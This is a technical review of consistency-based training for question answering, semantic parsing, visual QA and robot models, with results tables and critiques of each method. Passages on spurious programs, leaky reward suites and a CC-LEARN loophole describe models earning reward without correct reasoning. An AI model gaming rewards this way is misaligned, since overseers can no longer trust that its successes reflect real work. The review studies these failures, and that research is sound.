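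They did not use this model on football passages. One passage describes touchdown passes of 3, 14 and 77 yards. When they selected the number 3, the model typically wrote a question like "How many yards was the TD pass?", as if there were only one. A pair based on that question could teach "find" to select a single pass where it should select three.

As with the template questions, the module network had no answer labels for these, even though the generator started from a chosen answer.

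### Better answers and more accurate selections

Every source of pairs improved the module network's performance on 2,456 test questions. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a correct one.

| Model | Validation F1 | Test F1 | Test exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTMSN | 66.2 | 72.8 | 70.3 |
| Module network without pairs | 62.6 | 70.3 | 67.0 |
| With existing pairs | 66.0 | 71.0 | 67.8 |
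| With template pairs | 66.2 | 72.3 | 69.2 |
| With generated pairs | 63.7 | 71.2 | 68.4 |
| With all pairs | 66.3 | 73.5 | 70.5 |

(Test scores are higher because each test question has five acceptable answers.)

The improvement from 70.3 to 73.5 is statistically significant (p = 0.01). The lead over MTMSN is much smaller, at 0.7 points of F1 and 0.2 of exact match. Gupta and colleagues trained each model only twice and kept the run with the better validation score, so the table doesn't show how much the results vary between runs. The ranking of the three sources is also uncertain. Existing pairs, for instance, added 3.4 points on the validation set but only 0.7 on the test set.

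The selections changed far more than the answers. On the annotated questions from Subramanian and colleagues, the overall faithfulness error fell from 46.3 to 13.0, and the error for "find" fell from 14.3 to 4.4. The overall figures exceed the error of every single module, so they are not averages and are not comparable to the averages of 11.2 and 6.5 above.

Two other steps improved even though no pair compared their outputs. The error for "filter" fell from 21.0 to 5.7, and the error for the modules that look up numbers and dates fell from 30.6 to 8.3. These modules work on the output of "find", so they have a better chance of learning their own task when "find" selects correctly. The error for the module that moves from an event to a detail, such as the kicker's name, rose slightly from 0.9 to 1.4.

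### Programs the network had not seen

If the modules have learned their intended steps, they should also work in new arrangements. Gupta and colleagues held some program forms out of training and used them for two out-of-distribution tests.

The arithmetic test contains sums and differences of values that the network must first work out. For example, to calculate the difference between the highest and lowest levels of arsenic linked to skin cancer, it must find both levels before subtracting. In the other test, the network must filter events before picking the largest or smallest, as in "Who scored the shortest touchdown in the first half?"

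| Test F1 | MTMSN | Module network without pairs | Module network with pairs | Without pairs, correct program supplied | With pairs, correct program supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 44.1 | 29.5 | 47.2 | 42.1 | 54.7 |
| Filter, then largest or smallest | 59.3 | 55.6 | 62.3 | 59.7 | 71.5 |

Training with pairs added 17.7 points in the arithmetic test and 6.7 in the other test. When both networks were given the correct program, pairs added 12.6 and 11.8 points, so the modules themselves must have improved. Supplying the program also raised the scores of the network trained with pairs by 7.5 and 9.2 points. Its parser still made many mistakes on new forms of question, and a consistency loss on "find" does little to correct those.

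Gupta and colleagues warn that these test sets are small. When the module network generated its own programs, its lead over MTMSN had a p-value of 0.5, so it could easily be noise. The lead was significant at p = 0.05 when the module network was given correct programs, but MTMSN was given no comparable help. The tests therefore support the claim that training on pairs improves a module network, but they do not establish that the improved network generalises better than one without modules.

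### Why two kinds of question were not enough

To see which pairs mattered, Gupta and colleagues trained only on questions asking for a maximum, a minimum or a count, and varied which of these types had a constructed partner.

| Types with pairs | F1, maximum and minimum | F1, count | Faithfulness error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 36.2 | 110.4 |
| Maximum and minimum | 85.5 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
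| Maximum and count | 81.4 | 43.0 | 99.2 |
| All three | 85.4 | 58.8 | 25.9 |

Pairs for maximum and minimum questions halved the faithfulness error but added only 3.5 points to counting. Pairs for maximum and count questions added 6.8 points to counting but reduced the error by only a tenth. All three types together added 22.6 points to counting, more than twice the sum of the other two gains.

The output of "find" is a list of weights, and the same list can serve both a "longest" and a "how many" question about a passage even if the weights differ between field goals. If "find" returned an exact set, we would expect a different result, because a selection shared by the two questions would have to contain every field goal, as the count of possible selections showed earlier.

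The formula for "longest" and its mirror image for "shortest" give the probabilities below for the three kicks. The weights are illustrative, not measured from the network.

| Weights on the 22-, 35- and 48-yard kicks | Probability of the right "longest" | Probability of the right "shortest" | Faithfulness error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 3.30 |
| 1%, 1%, 98% | over 99.9% | 3.0% | 9.23 |
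| 5%, 5%, 90% | 99.9% | 14.3% | 6.10 |
| 49%, 2%, 49% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 5.34 |

Suppose "find" gives weights of 5%, 5% and 90% for both "longest" and "how many". The consistency loss is zero because the outputs are identical. The longest kick is almost certain to be chosen. "Count" still receives weight in three separate places. It multiplies its input by up to ten before processing it, so it could learn to treat even the small weights as kicks. All the losses can therefore be low even though "find" has mostly selected one kick.

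A "shortest" question gives these weights a high loss, because its answer would have a probability of only 14.3%. With just "longest" and "shortest", the shared weights with the lowest loss put half on each extreme and nothing on the middle kick. That is closer to the correct selection but doesn't work for counting, which fits the second row of the results. Adding the count question pushes "find" to restore the middle kick.

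The trained "count" module adds further freedom because it can adapt to the output of "find" and may learn to produce the right number from a wrong selection. A fixed rule that counted the selected items would return 1 for a single kick, whatever the expected answer.

Gupta and colleagues attribute the result to the gap described earlier, where a "longest" question and its constructed partner can both select the longest kick.

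### What the method requires

Pairs require a program for each question but no new answers. All 23,215 questions in the combined dataset had programs, which came either from hand-written rules or from paid annotators who had broken questions into steps for another project. The programs give the order of the steps but not their results, so they cost less to produce than marking every field goal. They are still labels, however, and a designer has to fix the list of modules before anyone can write them.

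The dataset covers only about a quarter of DROP. The network cannot answer "Who caught the most touchdown passes?", for example, because it would have to count separately for each player. Gupta, Lin and colleagues found that training on such questions makes the modules worse at their own steps, because they adapt to reasoning they were not designed for. On DROP's full validation set, their network scored 65.4 F1 even with an added module for addition and subtraction, while MTMSN scored 72.8.

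A catch-all module that answers directly from the passage would extend coverage. When Subramanian and colleagues included one, F1 rose from 60.8 to 63.5, but the faithfulness error also rose, from 6.9 to 9.5. The module lets the network bypass the steps that a consistency loss is meant to protect.

Gupta and colleagues expect their loss to work for any model with an interpretable intermediate decision, including ordinary attention weights. They tested it on one type of network, built on one version of BERT, using one English dataset.

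### Later uses of shared steps

Some researchers continued to improve module networks for DROP without using pairs. *Improving Numerical Reasoning Skills in the Modular Approach for Complex Question* (2021) gave the modules more information about the question and strengthened the link between entities and nearby numbers, which raised F1 by 3.0 points. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Neural Module Networks to Do Arithmetic*, also gave modules direct access to the question, and added modules for addition and subtraction. Counting improved from 54.2 to 60.2 F1. That score measures answers, so it doesn't show whether the selections improved. More access to the question also gives a module more of the information it would need to take a shortcut.

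By 2025, researchers had applied the idea of shared steps to language models that write their own programs. *Self-supervised Analogical Learning using Language Models* (Zhou, Jain and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar problem. Dan Roth, who also worked on the 2021 loss, was part of the team. GPT-4 correctly answered that Gandhi was absent from India's independence celebration in 1947. It got a question about Bruce Lee and a less famous event wrong, although the reasoning was the same and it could recall where he had been.

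Their method has the model turn a question into an abstract form and write 20 similar questions. The model answers each one ten times, and the method keeps the questions on which at least nine answers agree. It then writes programs for these questions and tests each program on the others. Programs that give the expected answers on enough of the other questions become training examples. The method outperformed the original models and other baselines by 2% to 20% across several reasoning benchmarks.

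The method learns from questions without using their correct answers, although the model first needs a few hundred worked examples of each subtask. It uses agreement to select training examples, whereas Gupta and colleagues used agreement as a loss on an internal step. Agreement does not always mean that an answer is correct. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the mathematics problems for which ten generated programs gave the same answer, about one in ten of the shared answers to the remaining 601 problems was wrong.

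*CC-LEARN* (Ye, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to write one program for six questions with the same structure, such as whether two films are both documentaries about a certain country. The program's steps cannot change from one question to the next. In the main version, the model earns a reward for correct answers only if the program gets at least four of the six right, which makes it harder to succeed by accident. Scoring the program requires a known answer to every question. Other language models supplied the answers to the new questions, and human checkers found 92% of a sample correct.

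On the science questions in ARC-Challenge, the programs answered at least four questions correctly in 29.8% of groups. The figure was 29.2% when Ye and colleagues rewarded each correct answer separately, and 25.4% when they trained on the original questions alone. Each figure has a margin of error of about four points. On the easier ARC questions, separate rewards did better, at 41.6% against 39.6%. The results give no clear evidence that requiring joint success improves on training on the similar questions one at a time.

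Other recent methods reward each step for being correct. *GlobalRAG* (2025) scores a model's answer to each sub-question by its similarity to the correct answer. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) gives credit for a sub-answer only if it and all earlier ones are right. If a problem has three sub-questions and the model gets only the second wrong, it receives a sixth of the maximum reward, even if its final answer is right. These rewards can expose a step that is wrong in the same way every time, which agreement between questions cannot, but they require correct sub-answers.

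Pairs can also be used for testing. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) examines whether a language model has worked out an intermediate value before it writes its reasoning. Before any reasoning was written, a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, recovered the intermediate value 64% of the time and the final answer 32% of the time. A model may hold a value without using it, so the study also exchanges internal states between paired problems, including pairs with the same final answer that differ in one of the numbers leading to it.

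## Mapping a shared phrase to the same program parts

For reading comprehension, the module network had a correct program for each training question and had to learn what the steps should do. Semantic parsing reverses this, because the functions are already defined and the parser has to learn which ones to write when it translates a sentence into a program. For example, "yellow" always returns exactly the yellow objects. In the weakly supervised version, the training data give the right result for each sentence but not the program, which is therefore the latent decision. The programs are missing because few people can write the code, while most can answer a question about a table.

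### Programs that are right by accident

*Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* (Pasupat and Liang, 2016) includes a table of race results with the question "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?", to which the answer is Thailand. The intended program finds the last row with a first place and returns its venue. Another program returns the venue of the race with the longest time, which is also Thailand. A third subtracts one from the year in the last row and looks up the venue for that year.

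A *spurious* program gives the right result but has the wrong meaning. In *Learning to Compositionally Reason over Natural Language*, Gupta (2021) compares spurious programs to the wrong "find" selections that still led to right answers.

Pasupat and Liang found about 25,000 programs per question that gave the right answer, even with a limit on program length. To identify the spurious ones, they shuffled the contents of each table and paid people to answer the question again for five altered versions. The new answers ruled out 92.1% of the spurious programs, but the method required these extra labels, and some were wrong or ambiguous. In 11.3% of the examples, no program matched the new answers.

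Training can also entrench a spurious program. In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) explain that standard methods strengthen each successful program in proportion to its current probability. If a spurious program starts out 100 times as probable as the correct one, it gets about 99% of the reinforcement, although both receive the same reward. Short programs tend to start with higher probability, and many spurious programs are short.

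Language models trained with rewards have a similar problem. *FAPO* (2025) used a model as a judge and found unreliable reasoning in 20–40% of the attempts that reached a correct answer. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) covers 2,821 cases in which code earned a reward but failed stricter tests. The code was wrong in about 48% of these cases, and in some of the others the stricter test was at fault.

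### One sentence, four images

NLVR, a dataset of sentences about simple images, makes accidental success especially easy. Each image has three boxes containing coloured shapes, and the parser receives a list of the objects instead of the pixels. A program can return only "true" or "false". Dasigi, Gardner and colleagues (2019) point out in *Iterative Search for Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* that half of all valid programs give the right result for any one image.

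Most sentences come with four images, so a program that guesses at random has a 1 in 16 chance of being right on all of them. In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples*, Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues (2017) rewarded a program only if it was right on all four. The parser's program met this standard for 67.4% of sentences in the development set, compared with 11.2% when they rewarded each image separately. Papers on NLVR call this measure "consistency", but "four-image score" is a clearer name because it compares results with labels, not paired inputs with each other.

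Goldman and colleagues also linked different sentences by replacing specific words with categories, so that "There are exactly 3 yellow squares touching the wall" and "There are at least 2 blue circles touching the wall" had the same abstract form. The parser kept a record of how often each abstract program succeeded and tried the most successful ones first. A program that is right by luck for one sentence is likely to fail on others of the same form. Without this record, the four-image score was 56.1%. The method only links sentences that match as a whole, so it excludes those that share only a phrase.

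### The consistency reward

In *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021) work with a parser, which writes a program as a series of separate choices called actions. They therefore reward programs that use the same actions for the same phrase, whereas the field-goal experiments, which all three had also worked on, penalised the KL divergence between the outputs of "find".

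Take the sentence "There is a yellow object above a black object", and suppose one image shows a tower with a yellow block on top, a black block in the middle and another yellow block at the bottom. The intended program is

objExists(yellow(above(black(allObjs))))

The program starts with all the objects, keeps the black ones, finds the objects above them, keeps the yellow ones among those, and checks that at least one remains. It returns "true", but so do programs that check only for a yellow object, only for a black object, or for a black object above a yellow one.

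The sentence's partner is "There are 2 boxes with a yellow object above a black object". The reward for a candidate program takes four steps:

1. Find the phrase that the sentences share, here "yellow object above a black object".
2. Find the actions tied to that phrase. As the parser writes each action, it spreads attention weights that add up to 1 over the words of the sentence. An action counts if at least 0.6 of its weight falls on the phrase.
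3. Compare the candidate's actions with those of each program the parser proposes for the partner, leaving out proposals that give wrong results. The measure is F1, which for two sets is twice the number of shared actions divided by the sum of the sets' sizes.
4. Average the F1 scores, weighting each by the probability the parser gives to that partner program.

As an illustration, suppose the partner has two remaining proposals. Program A correctly uses "yellow", "above" and "black" for the phrase and has a probability of 0.7. Program B counts boxes with any yellow object, so it uses only "yellow", and has a probability of 0.3.

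| Candidate checks for | Actions tied to the phrase | F1 with A | F1 with B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow above black | yellow, above, black | 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Any yellow object | yellow | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Any black object | black | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Black above yellow | black, above, yellow | 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 |

For the first candidate, the reward is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Training adds this to the ordinary reward, which is 1 if the program is right on all four images and 0 otherwise. The correct program gets a total reward of 1.85, and the check for any yellow object gets 1.65 if it is also right on all four images.

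In the last row, the reward can't distinguish yellow above black from black above yellow because sets have no order. Only the images can rule out the reversed program.

The reward also depends on the probabilities the parser already assigns for the partner sentence. If B had a probability of 0.7 and A had 0.3, the check for any yellow object would get a reward of 0.85 and the correct program 0.65. Rewarding agreement would then strengthen a mistake that both sentences share.

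### When correct programs disagree

The method assumes that correct programs treat a shared phrase alike. Gupta and colleagues found that the language Dasigi and colleagues had designed for NLVR often broke this assumption. For "There are items of at least two different colors", the correct program was

objColorCountGrtEq(2, allObjs)

and for "There is a box with items of at least two different colors", it was

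boxExists(memberColorCountGrtEq(2, allBoxes))

The second program uses a macro, a ready-made function that combines several steps. The macro calls the first function internally to check the colours in each box, but the parser treats the two names as unrelated. If the actions tied to the phrase are the function and the number 2, these two correct programs have an F1 of 0.5. A pair of wrong programs that both used the same function could score 1, in which case the reward would favour them over the correct pair.

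Gupta and colleagues removed such macros and added a general function, boxFilter, which keeps the boxes that pass a given test. The test can be objColorCountGrtEq(2), which the first sentence also needs, so the F1 rises to 1. Programs can become longer without the macros, which had also made the search for programs easier.

The redesign can help even without the reward, because every sentence containing "different colors" now provides evidence for the same translation. In the old language, the parser had to learn one translation of the phrase for boxes and another for whole images.

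### Most of the gain came from the language

To find pairs, Gupta and colleagues listed 11 groups of interchangeable phrases by hand, such as "black block at the top" and "the top is black". They paired each sentence containing one of these phrases with a random sentence containing a phrase from the same group. This gave 1,579 pairs covering 1,420 of the 3,163 training sentences. They started from Dasigi and colleagues' parser and made the two changes in turn.

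| Parser | Public test, accuracy | Public test, four-image score | Development set, four-image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.4% | 61.3% | 64.8% |
| With the new language | 86.0% | 69.6% | 73.6% |
| With the new language and the reward | 86.3% | 71.0% | 75.9% |

The new language added 8.3 points to the four-image score on the public test, and the reward added 1.4. On the hidden test set, the full system scored 74.0%, against 64.3% for the original parser. The paper's headline improvement of 10 points is this difference, which includes the effects of both changes, so it greatly overstates the effect of the reward alone.

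The results are averages over ten training runs, and the reward's gains in four-image score are statistically significant. The significance test accounts for variation between runs but not for the choice of test sentences. The public test has 266 sentences, so a difference of 1.4 points is about four sentences. The four-image score is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, because a spurious program can still give the right answer on all four images.

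Dasigi and colleagues had already given the parser a lexicon of fewer than 40 rules that link words to actions, such as "yellow" to the yellow filter, and they penalised programs that left out the linked actions. When they trained without a good starting point, the lexicon raised the four-image score from 12.0% to 43.6%. The lexicon already penalises a program that checks only for a yellow object, because that program omits the actions for "above" and "black", so the consistency reward probably had fewer mistakes to correct.

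### The reward under a wider search

*Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (Lee, Kim and Jung, 2023) reports a further test. Lee and colleagues kept the new language but changed how the parser searches for programs during training. If no candidate contained every action the lexicon required, they doubled the number of candidates and searched again, up to five times. They trained this version with and without the consistency reward, then added their own filter. The table gives four-image scores averaged over the public and hidden tests.

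| Consistency reward | Original search | Wider search | Wider search with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 69.9% | 74.0% | 75.2% |
| Yes | 72.5% | 72.5% | 73.7% |

The reward added 2.6 points with the original search, but with the wider search the parser did 1.5 points worse with the reward than without it. The gap was only 0.3 points on the development set, and Lee and colleagues averaged four runs, so this is better evidence that the benefit disappeared than that the reward does harm.

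The wider search alone added 4.1 points, more than the reward had. Perhaps both changes mainly helped the parser find programs that use all the right words, which would leave little for the second to add. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation. The reward's gain disappears when the search changes, so it is much less robust than the gain from the new language.

### Comparing results instead of actions

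The filter compares programs by their outputs. For each training sentence, Lee and colleagues took the candidates that gave the right results and ran them on about 80 images belonging to similar sentences. Each candidate returned "true" or "false" for each image. A program's score was the share of images on which it matched the majority, and the filter removed programs that scored below 0.8.

This comparison needs no correct labels for the additional images, and it avoids two weaknesses of comparing actions. First, programs with the same meaning can have different actions. A check for a yellow object above a black one and a check for a black object below a yellow one give the same result on every image, but their action sets have an F1 of only two thirds. Second, programs with different meanings can have the same actions. Reversing the correct program from yellow above black to black above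 yellow leaves the action set unchanged but gives different results on many images.

The filter added 1.2 points both with and without the consistency reward, and both gains were statistically significant. However, it lowered performance with the original search, perhaps because there were too few candidates for a useful vote. The gain also depended on giving more weight to votes from programs that matched the lexicon. With equal votes, the score without the reward was 74.1%, almost the same as with no filter. When votes were weighted by the parser's probabilities, it fell to 72.5%, probably because spurious programs with high probabilities gained more influence.

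Lee and colleagues checked the filter by hand on 30 training sentences. Almost everything it removed was spurious, but it missed 60% of the spurious programs. A stricter filter, which removed every program that ever disagreed with the majority, caught 82% of them, but the trained parser did worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that the stricter filter discards too many correct programs early in training, when the majority is less reliable.

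Even late in training, the majority choice could be wrong. For "There are 2 black blocks", it was "at least two" rather than "exactly two", which Lee and colleagues count as a mistake. Goldman and colleagues had listed the opposite choice, "exactly two" over "at least two", among their parser's errors.

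## Requiring only the final answers to agree

Comparing intermediate steps requires a model that exposes them, as the module network and the parser do. Most models return only an answer. Requiring only the final answers to agree works with any model, but it needs pairs whose answers have a known relation, and the answers to the field-goal questions have no known relation.

### Opposite questions and chains of causes

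The answers to comparison questions are often related in this way. *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering* (Asai and Hajishirzi, 2020) uses two rules. Under symmetry, replacing a word with its opposite reverses the answer. The sun appears larger from Mercury than from Earth, so replacing "larger" with "smaller" in the question changes the answer from Mercury to Earth. Under transitivity, two answers imply a third. If a tsunami makes wood wetter, and wetter wood weathers more, then a tsunami leads to more weathering.

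A program applied these rules to the training questions, using 64 pairs of opposites that annotators had written and adding or removing "not". The rules also supply the new answers, so every generated question has a label. Asai and Hajishirzi then added a consistency loss for each rule:

symmetry loss = |ln p(a|q) − ln p(a′|q′)|

transitivity loss = |ln p(a₁|q₁) + ln p(a₂|q₂) − ln p(a₃|q₃)|

Here p(a|q) is the probability that the model gives to the labelled answer a for question q, and q′ is the opposite question. If the model gives Mercury 0.9 and Earth 0.6, the symmetry loss is 0.41. The loss would be zero if both had a probability of 0.2, because it depends only on whether the two probabilities are equal. Only the task loss rewards correct answers. The transitivity loss can penalise a good answer. If the first two answers each have a probability of 0.9, it pulls the third towards 0.81,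 so a third answer with a probability of 0.95 gives a loss of 0.16.

They tested the method with RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on cause-and-effect questions (WIQA), comparisons of physical quantities (QuaRel) and comparison questions from HotpotQA. "Violations" is the percentage of examples on which the answers broke a rule.

| Training | WIQA accuracy | WIQA violations | QuaRel accuracy | QuaRel violations | HotpotQA F1 | HotpotQA violations |
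|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 77.5 | 12.0 | 80.0 | 19.2 | 75.5 | 65.2 |
| With generated questions | 78.3 | 6.0 | 84.7 | 13.3 | 78.0 | 6.3 |
| With generated questions and consistency loss | 78.5 | 5.8 | 85.0 | 10.3 | 76.9 | 7.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the generated questions. The paper's headline 58% cut in HotpotQA violations is a fall of 58 percentage points, from 65.2% to 7.2%. Training on the generated questions without the consistency loss produced a slightly larger fall. Before this training, RoBERTa often gave the same answer to opposite questions. For example, it named the same shrub, rhodotypos, when asked which of two plants was native to Asia and which was not, apparently because it matched the words "native to" in the passage. A labelled opposite question already penalises this shortcut, so the consistency loss adds little.

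### Using the same part of an image

A model can also give a correct answer that conflicts with its answer to a simpler question. One image model correctly answered "yes" when asked whether a banana was ripe enough to eat, then answered that the bananas in the picture were mostly green. In *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020) collected 238,000 simple "perception" questions like the one about colour, each linked to a "reasoning" question that depends on it. When Pythia, a leading model of 2018, answered a reasoning question correctly, it also got the linked perception question right 71.7% of the time.

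Their method, SQuINT, constrains attention as well as answers:

loss = difference in attention + 0.1 × error on the reasoning answer + error on the perception answer

The first term is the mean squared difference between the attention weights that the model gives to each part of the image for the two questions. For the second term, the model has to answer the reasoning question using the attention weights from the perception question. Both answer terms use labels.

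SQuINT raised consistency from 71.7% to 76.8%, but ordinary training on the new labelled questions reached 76.2%. Selvaraju and colleagues also tested on a balanced set of perception questions, to check whether answer biases were inflating consistency. SQuINT scored 75.8% on that set, against 75.7% for the original model, so much of the gain on the full set probably came from learning which answers were common. The correlation between the two attention patterns did rise, from 0.71 to 0.75. Even with perfect agreement, though, a model could still use a shortcut, such as attending to the banana both times and judging ripeness by its size.

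### One program for six questions

*CC-LEARN*, the 2025 method in which one program must answer six similar questions, makes a stronger demand than a pair does. Ye and colleagues call the six questions a cohort and build it in three steps:

1. A language model replaces the details of a question with placeholders. "Are Control Room and Meeting Resistance both documentary films that involve Iraq?" becomes "Are Film1 and Film2 both DocumentaryType films that involve Country?"
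2. A larger language model fills the placeholders with new details to make five more questions.
3. Three language models check the answers.

The training set began with 5,000 questions, 1,000 from each of five benchmarks. Human checkers found that 96.7% of a sample of 150 generated questions followed their template.

A language model with 7 billion parameters then writes the program. It receives the template, the names of the placeholders and the answer options, but none of the film titles. The program can look up facts by asking a second model simple questions, such as whether Film1 is a documentary. The second model has instructions to refuse anything that needs several steps, so that the program cannot just pass on the original question. This filter is unreliable, as the second model refused 72% of the original multi-step questions but also 46% of the simple factual questions in a separate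 test.

The program runs on all six questions and earns

reward = 0.2 × correct answers + lookup term − 0.1 × questions with a refused lookup

The lookup term is −0.6 if the program makes no lookups, 0 if it makes one and 0.6 if it makes more. In the joint version, correct answers count only if there are at least four. Suppose a program makes two successful lookups and gets three questions right. It scores 0.6 in the joint version and 1.2 when each answer counts separately. With four right, it scores 1.4 in both, so the fourth answer adds 0.8 in the joint version and 0.2 in the separate one. Training samples five programs at a time and strengthens those that score above the group's average.

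Scoring six questions together does not help if they all have the same answer. In the example that Ye and colleagues give to the question-writing model, The Beatles and ABBA are both related to music, Marvel and DC to comics, and NASA and SpaceX to space exploration, so every answer is "yes". A program could earn the maximum reward of 1.8 on such a cohort by making two lookups, ignoring the results and returning "yes". Cohorts with mixed answers would prevent this.

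The test set had 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, and each question had five variants. The benchmarks were ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, which cover school science, CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday knowledge, StrategyQA, which has yes/no questions with unstated steps, and HotpotQA. Under the stricter of two measures, a program succeeds if it correctly answers at least five of the six questions in a group, made up of the original and its variants. The last column averages the results across the five benchmarks.

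| Training | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 13.6% | 22.6% | 20.6% | 6.8% | 27.2% | 18.2% |
| Imitating 500 correct programs | 14.4% | 24.2% | 25.0% | 6.2% | 27.8% | 19.5% |
| Rewards on original questions only | 19.4% | 28.6% | 28.2% | 7.0% | 27.6% | 22.2% |
| Separate rewards on all six questions | 20.8% | 30.6% | 28.4% | 7.0% | 28.0% | 23.0% |
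| Joint reward on all six questions | 22.0% | 30.0% | 28.8% | 7.8% | 29.0% | 23.5% |

About three quarters of the average gain over the original model came from rewards on the original questions alone. Adding similar questions contributed 0.8 points, and joint scoring another 0.6. The margin of error on each benchmark is two to four points, so these two differences could easily be due to chance. Ye and colleagues write that joint scoring matched or beat separate scoring on all five benchmarks under this measure, but it was slightly behind on ARC-Easy.

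Many of the failures probably came from the lookups. Random guessing on six yes/no questions would get at least four right 34% of the time, yet the jointly trained model did so for only 16.0% of StrategyQA cohorts. With a larger lookup model in both training and testing, the figure was 34.8%. A reward based on final answers therefore penalises some sound programs for wrong or missing facts.

Ye and colleagues also asked two people to compare the programs themselves on 100 questions. They preferred the program from joint training 47% of the time, the one from separate rewards 30%, and the one from imitation 23%. This is more direct evidence of better reasoning than the benchmark scores, although the sample is small. The experiments used only one program-writing model and one group of training settings, and the paper lists both as limitations.

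### When a small change must alter the answer

A model can become more consistent by ignoring differences that matter. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* that training language models to give the same answer with and without a hint reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones. A complementary constraint uses pairs of inputs that look almost the same but need different answers.

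Dua, Dasigi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Instance Bundles for Reading Comprehension*, group such questions into bundles. One bundle asks whether Marsilea or Brabejum, two groups of plants, has more species, and then which has fewer. On bundles like this, a model with ordinary training gave an answer roughly the same probability for both questions. The most effective of their losses compares the two questions for a fixed answer:

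loss = −ln [p(a|q) / (p(a|q) + p(a|q′))]

If the model ignores the word that differs, the two probabilities are equal and the loss is 0.69. If it gives "Marsilea" a probability of 0.8 for the first question and 0.1 for the second, the loss is 0.12. Probabilities of 0.08 and 0.01 give the same loss, although the model would then almost never answer "Marsilea" to either question. Dua and colleagues therefore add this term, which performed badly on its own, to the ordinary loss on the answer.

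On comparison questions from HotpotQA, adding generated opposite questions raised F1 from 77.9 to 80.7, and adding the new loss raised it to 84.3. The share of validation bundles with every answer correct rose from 51.2% to 76.7% with the generated questions and to 87.3% with the loss. The original training data for ROPES, a dataset about applying a described cause to a new situation, already contain questions that differ by a word or two. The loss still raised exact match on the ROPES validation set from 65.7% to 76.6%, a gain that new questions cannot explain.

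The method depends on finding close alternatives. On Quoref, a dataset with no natural bundles, Dua and colleagues sampled other answers from the model. Most were ungrammatical versions of the model's first choice, and F1 rose only from 84.8 to 85.0.

The same constraint can also help without retraining. At test time, Dua and colleagues generated the opposite question and matched the two answers to the two questions in whichever way gave the higher total score. This raised the ordinary model's F1 from 79 to 85.5, close to the 85.8 that the new loss achieved without matching. Combining the new loss with matching gave 90.1. The ordinary model's improvement suggests that its probabilities often distinguished the two questions correctly even when its separate answers did not.

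Opposite questions are easy to label because there are only two possible answers. A robot given a new instruction needs a new movement, and there may be no recording of it. *Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. One test uses cubes and plates in four colours. In the training demonstrations, the robot puts each cube on the plate of the same colour, so the other 12 combinations have no demonstration.

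Ordinary training allows a shortcut. Once the robot is holding the blue cube, the model can predict from the image alone that the cube will go to the blue plate, so it can ignore the instruction. Three models with ordinary training completed 99% to 100% of the demonstrated combinations but only 1% to 8% of the others. In a separate test, a model told to put a wine bottle on the stove put it on a rack instead, as in its demonstrations. With no instruction, the model turned on the stove in one trial and put a bowl on a plate in another.

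Yang and colleagues' CRAFT keeps the image and changes the instruction. For example, the robot may be holding the blue cube when the new instruction names the green plate. No demonstration shows what to do from this position, but another demonstration shows the robot putting the green cube on the green plate. CRAFT divides the model's internal information into a "skill" part, which reflects the current step, and a "state" part, which comes only from the image. It combines the skill part from the changed instruction with the state part from the green-plate demonstration, and trains the model to predict the movement in that demonstration from the combination.

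Other changes should have no immediate effect. For example, a new plate colour should not alter the robot's movement while it is still picking up the blue cube. CRAFT trains on these cases too. It also uses a contrastive objective to make skill parts interchangeable between demonstrations of the same skill but not between demonstrations of different skills, so it compares latents as well as outputs. The table gives success on the 12 undemonstrated combinations for two of the models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7.

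| Terms added to ordinary training | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| Contrastive objective | 0.3% | 6.1% |
| Contrastive objective and changes that preserve the current step | 0.4% | 5.3% |
| Contrastive objective and changes that alter the current step | 14.7% | 12.1% |
| All three | 84.2% | 72.1% |

Training on instruction changes that affect only a later step did not help by itself, probably because a model that ignores the instruction already gives the same movement in those cases. It helped a lot when combined with training on changes that alter the current step. On a real robot, π0.5 completed 43 of 60 undemonstrated trials with CRAFT and 9 of 60 with ordinary training.

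The simulated scores are probably somewhat inflated, because Yang and colleagues used the same trials to choose the best saved version of each model and to report its performance. CRAFT needs a skill label for each part of a demonstration, and it assumes that the steps always come in the same order and that the demonstrations cover every skill. When the task included a third step, pressing a coloured button, the three models' success rates were lower, at 32% to 63%.

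### Can a model memorise answers that agree?

A large model could store "Mercury" for one question and "Earth" for its opposite without comparing anything. The answers would be consistent, so an output-level loss could not detect that the comparison was missing. The objection is stronger when both questions have labels, because any model that answers both correctly already satisfies the rule. Requiring agreement then excludes no model that fits the labels and can only influence which of those models training finds.

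The loss sometimes does not help. On HotpotQA, Asai and Hajishirzi's consistency loss gave no improvement over training on labelled opposite questions. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that sorts requests by intent, whose contrastive training already grouped requests with the same label. Adding a loss for agreement between altered copies of a request changed accuracy from 91.6% to 90.9% and consistency from 89.4% to 89.0%, both within the noise.

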